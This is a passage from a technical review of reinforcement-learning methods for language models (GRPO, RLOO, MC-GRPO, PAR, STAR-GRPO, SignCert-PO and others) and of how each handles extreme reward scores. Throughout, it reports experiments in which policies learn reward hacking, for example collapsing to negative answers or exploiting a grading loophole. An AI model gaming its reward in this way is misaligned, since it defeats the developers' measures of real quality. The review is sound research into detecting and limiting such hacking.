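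This is the most direct evidence that RLOO is more vulnerable to an extreme reward, but it concerns how quickly the policy learns to hack. RLOO's training reward rose fastest and GRPO's slowest, and the judge compared the policies after equal amounts of training rather than at equal KL divergence. GRPO might have reached the same hacking rate with more steps. The KL penalty also differed in strength relative to the reward, because RLOO applied it in the reward and GRPO in the loss, both with a coefficient of 0.04. The paper's advice to avoid RLOO whenever a reward is exploitable is too broad to rest on results from one reward.

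When the flaw is modest and easy to exploit, dropping the division makes little difference. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a side goal. The side goal was either to respond in under 200 tokens or to give a negative final answer, which was correct for only about 5% of problems. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts. MO-GRPO standardizes the two rewards separately before adding them.

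| Training | Short responses, 1.7 billion | Short responses, 4 billion | Negative answers, 1.7 billion | Negative answers, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| GRPO, both rewards | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Dr. GRPO, both rewards | 17.4 | 21.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| MO-GRPO, both rewards | 15.1 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

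With the second side goal, models trained with each of the three methods gave negative answers almost 100% of the time. In a simplified model with three possible actions, Li, Woo and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update moves all probability to whichever behavior earns its reward more reliably, even if the policy starts out favoring correct answers. Their argument also covers Dr. GRPO, and therefore RLOO, which differs from Dr. GRPO by a constant factor.

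The methods give similar results because the hacked policy earns more reward. A model that always gives a negative answer earns about 0.5 per response, whereas the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained only on correctness would earn about 0.17 under the combined reward. Any method that maximizes this reward well should therefore hack it.

Changing the weights exposes a weakness specific to GRPO. With 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for a negative answer, always answering negatively earns about 0.12, while the correctness-trained model would earn 0.28. GRPO still drove the smaller model to negative answers 99.9% of the time, although the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving 61.6% of problems. When all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and only one is negative, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.5, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's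 rewards. RLOO would give it 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a lone correct answer. Li, Woo and colleagues ran Dr. GRPO, which drops this division, only with equal weights, so they did not test whether it would have prevented the collapse. It might not have, because the small bonus can still be easier to earn for a model that solves few problems at the start.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) also found reward hacking with and without division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Its main experiments used RLOO, which omits this step. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, which includes it, learned to exploit a loophole in the same way.

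There is even less evidence on PPO. In the customer-service experiment by Zhu and colleagues, described in the previous section, PPO collapsed roughly 50 to 100 steps later than GRPO. Without a comparison at equal KL divergence, the delay could mean that the critic made PPO less prone to exploiting the flaw or that PPO learned more slowly.

Results at one model size may not carry over to another, as DAPO's falling hacking rate suggests. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the ranking of training algorithms changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters. According to that paper, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) could not have detected such a change, even with 3,500 runs across 17 algorithms, because it used a single model size.

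## Which changes limit the damage from extreme scores?

In RLOO, an extreme score's effect on the update grows with its size. GRPO limits this effect by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but the division also removes almost all the difference between the clean responses' advantages. Dropping the division, or dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation instead, mostly replaces the second problem with the first. Other fixes change the score itself, the baseline and divisor, the distance between a score and its baseline, or the weight a response receives in the update.

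The table shows the effect of four of these changes on the group with scores of 1.0 to 1.6 and a faulty 11.7. GRPO's clean range was 2.62 before the error.

| Method | Response scored 1.0 | Response scored 1.6 | Extreme response | Clean range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.46 | −0.29 | 2.64 | 0.17 |
| GRPO, scores capped at 5 | −0.62 | −0.13 | 2.62 | 0.48 |
| GRPO, scores shaped by a sigmoid | −0.79 | 0.06 | 2.55 | 0.85 |
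| Median and median absolute deviation | −1.75 | 1.25 | 51.75 | 3.00 |
| Bounded distance from a robust center | −0.99 | 0.35 | 2.40 | 1.34 |

### Capping or shaping the score

A ceiling of 5 reduces the score of 11.7 to 5 before GRPO computes anything. This nearly triples the clean range but leaves it below a fifth of its original size, because 5 is still far from the other scores. A lower ceiling would help more on this prompt but do harm on others, because raw scores have a different zero point on each prompt. On a prompt where every response scores between 6 and 7, even a ceiling of 5 makes all the scores equal, so the prompt provides no training signal.

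Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, remove this offset by comparing each response with a reference response to the same prompt. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the score r with

σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the reference response's score. The result is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that a human would prefer the response to the reference. It lies between 0 and 1 and changes fastest when the two responses are about equally good. If the reference scores 1.35, a response scored 1.7 gets 0.59 and one scored 11.7 gets 0.99997, so the ten-point error adds only 0.41.

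To compare several ways of transforming the score, Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO for one pass over the prompts. A separate language model then judged the trained model's answers against those of the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where 50% means no change.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
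|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score standardized by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The policy trained on the raw score collapsed into reward hacking, and its answers more than doubled in length. Clipping around a running mean did not help, probably because the mean and the clipping window both rise as exploiting responses become common. In a separate run, a fixed ceiling of 5 reduced hacking. However, a fixed bound alone is not enough, because a policy trained with a steep sigmoid centered three points above the reference began hacking later in training, even though the sigmoid is also bounded. That curve gives almost no reward until a response scores well above the reference, then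 jumps to nearly the full reward.

Fu and colleagues compared the policies after the same amount of training, not at the same KL divergence. PAR's reward flattens as scores rise, so part of its lead may come from slower learning. They describe a related benefit, a much longer period in which a developer could stop training and get a good model.

These results only partly carry over to GRPO. Rescaling by a running minimum and maximum did well under PPO, but it subtracts one number from every score in a group and divides by another, so GRPO's standardization cancels it. GRPO also undoes some of PAR's flattening. If two responses score 4 and 6 points above the reference, PAR turns those scores into 0.982 and 0.998, which RLOO would barely distinguish. In a group of two, GRPO still gives the responses advantages of −1 and +1. When Fu and colleagues trained models on the HH conversations, PAR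 helped less under GRPO than under PPO and another method with a critic. They take this as a sign that much of PAR's benefit comes from giving the critic an easier target.

### A median baseline

A group's median hardly moves when one score becomes extreme. Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, therefore replaces GRPO's mean with the median b, and its standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from b:

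Aᵢ = (rᵢ − b) / (MAD + ε)

The policy samples one extra response per prompt, so the group has an odd number of responses. One response then has the median score and an advantage of zero. The program can leave it out of the gradient computation, so the update takes the same amount of computation as it would without the extra response.

In the example, the median is 1.35, the midpoint of the two middle scores, and the MAD is 0.2. The error changes neither number, so the seven clean responses keep the advantages they would have had without it, and the response scored 1.6 is encouraged again. However, the extreme response's advantage rises from 1.75 to 51.75, and an error of 100 points would raise it to about 502, because GRPO's ceiling of √(G−1) no longer applies.

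A smaller error can also have a large effect. If the clean scores followed a normal distribution with the within-group spread that Li, Tian and colleagues measured, the MAD would be about 0.11. An error of 1.165 points, one overall standard deviation, would then give a response that deserved the median score an advantage of about 10.

A noisy mean can also reverse the sign of a response's advantage. To measure how often this happens, Kim sampled 128 responses to each of 250 prompts and used all 128 to decide which responses should have a positive advantage. Kim then drew random subsets of 2, 4 or 8 responses and counted how often the subset's baseline gave the opposite sign. Reversals were most common in the smallest subsets, and the median produced fewer than the mean on all three combinations of model and dataset. The reported improvement for subsets of two is puzzling, because the median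 of two numbers is usually defined as their mean. The improvement would require a different definition, such as taking the lower of the two.

A second experiment reversed the signs of randomly chosen advantages during training. Reversing 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4 points. This probably overstates the harm from a noisy baseline, which reverses signs only for responses whose scores lie between it and the correct one. Random reversals also affect the clearest successes and failures.

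MC-GRPO improved accuracy over GRPO most when there were few responses per prompt. With two responses per prompt, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) reached 78.90% accuracy under GRPO and 83.54% under MC-GRPO. With eight, it reached 84.53% under GRPO and 84.60% under MC-GRPO. Across five combinations of model and dataset, the gain with two responses ranged from 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points.

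Kim also tested whether the extra response explained the gain. A control run sampled three responses, kept the mean as the baseline and dropped the response with the smallest advantage. It reached 79.68%, so the extra response explains little of the gain. But the paper lists the 83.54% run with four sampled responses in its main results and with three in the comparison with the control. If four is correct, the control sampled one response fewer than the run it was meant to match.

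None of these experiments included an extreme score. A rule computed the rewards. On GSM8K, an exact answer received 2, an equivalent number in a different form received 1.5, and any other answer received 0. Kim notes that the method's value with learned reward models is still unknown.

### When the median deviation is zero

The MAD is zero whenever more than half of a group's scores are equal, because the shared score is then the median and more than half of the distances from it are zero. This always happens when rewards are binary and the group has an odd number of responses. The divisor is then just the small constant ε. If three responses score 0, 0 and 1 and ε is 10⁻⁶, their advantages are 0, 0 and one million.

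Gradient-norm clipping and Adam can offset a factor of a million if it applies to every prompt, but with partial credit it does not apply to some prompts. On GSM8K, rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0 have a MAD of 0.5 and give advantages of 1, 0 and −3. Rewards of 2, 0 and 0 have a MAD of zero, so the correct answer gets an advantage of two million if ε is 10⁻⁶. The first prompt then has almost no influence in a batch that contains the second. The paper does not give the value of ε or describe a special rule for this case, so it is unclear how its runs weighted such prompts.

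Scores from a learned reward model rarely tie exactly, but rounding can create ties. In the earlier rounding example, where seven responses score 1.5 and the eighth is one rounding step higher, the median formula gives the eighth an advantage of about 7,800, while GRPO gives it 2.65.

Omitting the division avoids the problem. Kim combined the median baseline with Dr. GRPO, and this version scored 3.2 to 6.2 points higher than ordinary Dr. GRPO with two responses per prompt, so the median baseline seems to help even without the MAD. In the eight-score example, this version gives the clean responses advantages of −0.35 to 0.25 and the extreme one 10.35. It removes Dr. GRPO's push against the clean responses but keeps the oversized push toward the extreme one.

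### Bounding the distance from the center

Li, Tian and colleagues prove that a better baseline alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose a method subtracts a stable center from every score in a group and divides the results by a single number. If this divisor stays moderate as the error in an extreme score grows, the extreme response's advantage grows without limit, as happens with the median and MAD. If the divisor grows enough to limit that advantage, the differences among the clean responses' advantages shrink towards zero, as happens with GRPO's standard deviation. A method can avoid both problems only by treating scores far from the center differently from scores near it.

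Their method, RoVR-GSPO, does this with a bounded map. It modifies GSPO, a relative of GRPO that standardizes scores in the same way but uses a single probability ratio for each response instead of one per token. The first step finds a robust center θ. The program splits the group's scores into blocks, finds a center for each block that limits the pull of distant scores, and combines the block centers with a refined version of the median. The second step passes each distance u = rᵢ − θ through

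χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

The mapping leaves distances u much smaller than κ nearly unchanged and levels off at κ for large distances. With κ = 1, a distance of 0.2 becomes 0.196, a distance of 2 becomes 0.89, and a distance of 10 becomes 0.995. The last step divides the mapped distances by their root mean square.

If the eight scores form a single block, the error moves the robust center from 1.35 to 1.45, whereas it moves the mean to 2.6. The extreme response gets an advantage of 2.40, the response scored 1.6 gets a positive one, and the clean range is 1.34, about half of what it would be without the error. (With fewer than nine responses, the block design cannot guarantee protection against both a wholly corrupted block and stray errors in the other blocks.)

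Li, Tian and colleagues tested the parts of this calculation on real scores. They took 5,000 groups of 16 mathematics answers that a learned reward model had scored during earlier training, and added an error to one score at a time without changing the answers. The largest error was 16 times the overall standard deviation, or 18.6 points, which is more than a hundred times the typical spread within a group. The table gives medians across groups at that error, for which a perfect method would have values of 1, 1 and 0.

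| Method | Growth of the divisor | Clean contrast retained | Change in clean advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standardization | 27.400 | 0.036 | 0.982 |
| Robust center, no bounded map | 28.194 | 0.035 | 0.980 |
| Robust center and bounded map | 1.911 | 0.520 | 0.543 |

The error moved the ordinary mean by one overall standard deviation but the robust center by only 0.06. The robust center still preserved no additional clean contrast, because the extreme score inflated the divisor. The bounded map did preserve more, and its protection hardly depended on the size of the error. With an error of 4 standard deviations, it retained 0.529 of the contrast, compared with 0.145 for group standardization.

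The map loses about half of the contrast because κ = 1 is large compared with the typical distance from the center, which is about 0.165 in these groups. An extreme score still counts as a distance of 1, so it dominates the divisor. A rough calculation from those two distances predicts that the map retains 56% of the contrast, close to the measured figure. With κ = 0.5, it would retain about 80%, but real differences would shrink more. An answer one point above the center would count as 0.45 points above it, instead of 0.71 with κ = 1.

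No policy learned from the corrupted scores, so the test says nothing direct about training. Li, Tian and colleagues did train two models on mathematics with uncorrupted rewards, using three runs per setting. The full method raised average accuracy over five benchmarks for both models:

| Model | Gain with learned reward model | Gain with rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 3.97 points | 2.08 points |
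| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 1.96 points | 1.27 points |

Less than half of the 3.97-point gain came from the treatment of scores. RoVR-GSPO also changes how GSPO averages probability ratios over the tokens of a response, which limits the influence of a few unusual tokens. That change alone gained 2.20 points, and the reward part alone gained 1.00. Two thirds of the reward part's gain came from the 2025 AIME, where accuracy rose from 8.89% to 12.22%, equivalent to one more correct answer out of 30. On the other four benchmarks, the reward part gained 0.4 points on average. The gains with a rule-based reward, which cannot produce extreme scores, also suggest that the method's benefit in these runs came from something other than its handling of extreme scores.

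### What a single score cannot reveal

All of these repairs treat a deserved score of 11.7 the same as a mistaken one. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *STAR-GRPO* that no method using only the scores can tell the two apart. Their proof compares a situation in which every response deserves its score with one in which the scores are identical but every response deserves B points less. A detector that sees only the scores must raise the same alarms in both situations. Any alarm it raises is false in the first, and if it raises none, it misses every error in the second. Clipping the scores, taking their median or standardizing them does not help, because each is a calculation on the same numbers.

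The theorem rules out a detector that works in every situation, but score-only repairs can still be useful. A developer who has checked a reward model by hand may know that most scores ten points above the rest are mistakes, and can then reasonably cap them. But that knowledge comes from the checking, not the score, and it can become outdated as the policy starts to produce different text.

Choosing a repair that uses only scores therefore requires an assumption about how often extreme scores are deserved. The median and MAD suit cases where they usually are, because a truly excellent answer keeps its huge advantage, though so does an answer whose extreme score is a mistake. Capping, PAR and the bounded map are better suited to cases where extreme scores are usually undeserved. Under the bounded map, for example, an answer ten points above the center counts only 11% more than an answer two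 points above it.

Bounding the rewards reduces a deserving response's advantage much less in GRPO than in RLOO. GRPO already discards most of the size of an extreme score, so adding the bounded map lowers the advantage only from 2.64 to 2.40. In RLOO, shaping with PAR lowers the advantage of the response scored 11.7 from 10.4 to 0.51. The clean range shrinks proportionally less, from 0.69 to 0.17, so the extreme response's advantage falls from 15 times that range to about three times.

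Shaping can also change which behavior has the highest average reward. Suppose one way of answering always scores 2 points above the reference, and another scores 10 points above it half the time and equals it otherwise. The second has the higher average score, 5 points above the reference compared with 2, but under PAR the first has the higher average, 0.88 compared with 0.75. This prevents an exploit if the ten-point scores are mistakes, but if they are accurate, it trains the policy to avoid its best answers.

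### Using a second assessment

A second score for the same response adds information that the first lacks. STAR-GRPO collects a training score and a separate anchor score, and reduces a response's influence when the training score is much higher. Each response gets a reliability w between 0 and 1:

w = exp( −λ · max(0, S − q) )

Here S is the training score minus the anchor score, standardized using the usual value and spread of that difference. The threshold q sets how much disagreement is acceptable, and λ sets how quickly w falls beyond it. In one experiment with scores from 0 to 1, w stayed at 1 when the training score was up to 0.16 above the anchor, but fell to 0.49 when it was 0.2 above and to 0.07 when it was 0.3 above.

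STAR-GRPO uses each response's reliability, w, when it fits the group's center and a scale shared by the batch. It then applies a bounded curve like the one in RoVR-GSPO and multiplies by w again, so no response's advantage can exceed its reliability. Multiplying by w only after GRPO has computed the advantages would reduce the high-scoring response's advantage without correcting its effect on the others. In a group of eight with seven scores of 0 and one unsupported high score, GRPO gives each of the other seven responses an advantage of −0.38. Under STAR-GRPO, if the unsupported response has w = 0.01, its advantage is at most 0.01 and the advantage of each of the other seven moves by at most 0.0014.

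The method also multiplies each group's update by the group's average reliability, which shrinks the whole update when every response is doubtful. Relative weights alone could not do this, because halving every response's reliability leaves them unchanged. The method skips groups whose total reliability is too low.

Tian and colleagues tested STAR-GRPO on medical questions with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 16 responses per prompt. GPT-4o mini graded each response against a list of criteria to produce the training score. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded each response without the list to supply the anchor. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, judged the trained models.

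| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 0.5640 | 0.5492 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.2706 | 0.3174 |
| Training score minus judge's score | 0.2935 | 0.2318 |
| Share of criteria credited in training but not by the judge | 0.2464 | 0.2204 |

The judge's score rose while the training score fell slightly, as expected if reward hacking decreased. But the comparison uses one checkpoint per method and gives no error ranges, and GRPO was trained without the anchor. A fairer control would train GRPO on the average of the training and anchor scores, to show whether the benefit comes from the reliability weights or just from adding a second score.

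The two runs also handled failed grading calls differently. GRPO gave the affected response a score of zero and included this artificially low score in the group's mean and standard deviation, while STAR-GRPO gave the response zero reliability. This difference could account for some of STAR-GRPO's lead, although the usual scores were between 0 and 1, so a false zero was not far from the rest.

In an earlier experiment, a mismatch in how the training program passed responses to the reward model inflated the policy's scores. STAR-GRPO avoided the exploit by training on a second score without this flaw, which rose by 1.8 points. Ordinary GRPO, trained on the same second score as a control, gained 3.2 points and produced much shorter responses. This suggests that a developer with a trustworthy second score should first try training on it directly. It doesn't prove that STAR-GRPO's reliability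 weights did harm, because each method was run only once and the two averaged their losses over tokens differently.

The method misses two kinds of error even when its assessments are good. It lowers reliability only when the training score exceeds the anchor, so an undeserved low score keeps its full weight, although the bounded curve still limits its effect. Tian and colleagues also prove that an error shared equally by both assessments can't be detected from their difference. If both graders overrate confident answers by the same amount, the disagreement is zero and the policy can exploit the flaw freely.

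### Using the reward model's uncertainty

Other methods estimate how far to trust the first grader instead of adding a second. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model that predicts a range of plausible scores instead of a single number. They use held-out examples to adjust the ranges so that, for instance, 90% of them contain the true score. A wider range means that the response's score is less certain.

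Their method, UARM, converts each range into an error variance nᵢ. It subtracts the average error variance from the variance of the group's scores, which leaves an estimate v of the variance in true quality. The advantage is

Aᵢ = ( v / (v + nᵢ) ) · (rᵢ − r̄) / √v

The first factor is close to 1 for a confident score and close to 0 for a very uncertain one. The formula also magnifies noise less than GRPO does in groups of nearly equal responses. If all nᵢ are equal, each advantage is GRPO's advantage times the square root of the share of variance that reflects quality. In the earlier noise model, that multiplier is 0.45 for the prompt where errors made up 80% of the variance and 0.98 for the prompt where they made up 4%.

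UARM does not correct the baseline, though. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a good response in a group of four scores 8 and a verbose one mistakenly scores 20. The mean is 9, so GRPO gives the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the verbose one 1.66. UARM can reduce the verbose response's advantage almost to zero, but r̄ is still the ordinary mean of 9, so the good response still gets a negative advantage.

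One uncertain score can also nearly eliminate the advantages of its whole group. The variance of the four scores is about 44. If the verbose response has an error variance of 225 and the others have 1 each, the average error variance is 57. Because this exceeds 44, UARM sets v to a tiny positive number, which brings all four advantages close to zero. The formula makes this more likely than it should be because it divides the full width of a range by a factor meant for half the width. For normally distributed errors, the resulting error variance is four times too large.

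Pan and colleagues evaluated only the reward model. On the half of the test responses with the narrowest ranges, it explained 54% to 98% of the variation in true scores, depending on the dataset. An ordinary reward model tested on random halves explained 36% to 85%. This shows that the ranges can be used to find more reliable scores. Pan and colleagues also claim less reward hacking in the abstract, but their experiments include no policy trained with UARM, and they leave most of that work for later. The ranges come from held-out data similar to the reward model's training data, so they may be least accurate on the unfamiliar text that a drifting policy produces.

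### Testing whether an advantage could change sign

SignCert-PO needs neither a second grader nor a retrained reward model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the reward model's last layer would have to change before a response's advantage reversed its sign. That layer computes a score as w·h plus a constant, where h is the list of features that the rest of the network extracts from the response and w is a list of learned weights. With Dr. GRPO's advantages, the smallest change in w that could reverse the sign of Aᵢ is

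Dᵢ = |Aᵢ| / ‖hᵢ − h̄‖

where h̄ is the group's average feature list. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − e/Dᵢ, and chooses e so that a fixed share of the batch, such as 40%, has Dᵢ below e. Those responses get a negative multiplier, so the update treats them as if they belonged on the other side of the mean.

Ono and colleagues tested this using a larger model in place of human judgement. The larger model labelled the data for a smaller reward model, which was used to train the policy. The larger model then judged the results. The table gives the percentage of responses that it preferred to a reference answer. The last column shows the best of three competing methods, which need several reward models, a modified reward model or the reward model's training data.

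| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 47.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 48.6 |

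On the instruction-following task, Dr. GRPO made both models worse than they were before training, and SignCert-PO made them better. For the smallest summarization model, Ono and colleagues plotted true quality against KL divergence. Dr. GRPO's quality peaked and then fell, and even the peak was below SignCert-PO's final quality, so stopping Dr. GRPO at its peak would not have closed the gap. The evidence that SignCert-PO limits reward hacking is therefore stronger than the evidence for the other repairs. SignCert-PO barely increased the time per step.

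The result is limited because Ono and colleagues used the larger model's ratings to choose every method's settings, which a developer without a trustworthy judge could not do. SignCert-PO also still needed a KL penalty, since quality collapsed under both methods when the coefficient was only 0.001.

The method also does not specifically restrain extreme scores. Because Aᵢ = w·(hᵢ − h̄), Dᵢ equals the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and hᵢ − h̄. It therefore depends on the direction in which a response's features differ from the average, not on how far they differ. For example, if w has length 1 and e is 0.3, an extreme response with an advantage of 10 and a feature distance of 11 has Dᵢ = 0.91 and keeps two thirds of its advantage. A clean response with an advantage of 1.1 and a feature distance of 2 has Dᵢ = 0.55 and keeps less than half.

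Ono and colleagues acknowledge that a large error on one response can shift the group mean and reverse the signs of the other responses' advantages. Their test, SignCert-PO, may not detect these reversals. If the extreme response's features lie far out along w, they pull h̄ in the same direction, leaving all the clean responses on the opposite side. The clean responses' features then differ from h̄ mainly along w, so SignCert-PO rates their reversed signs as reliable.
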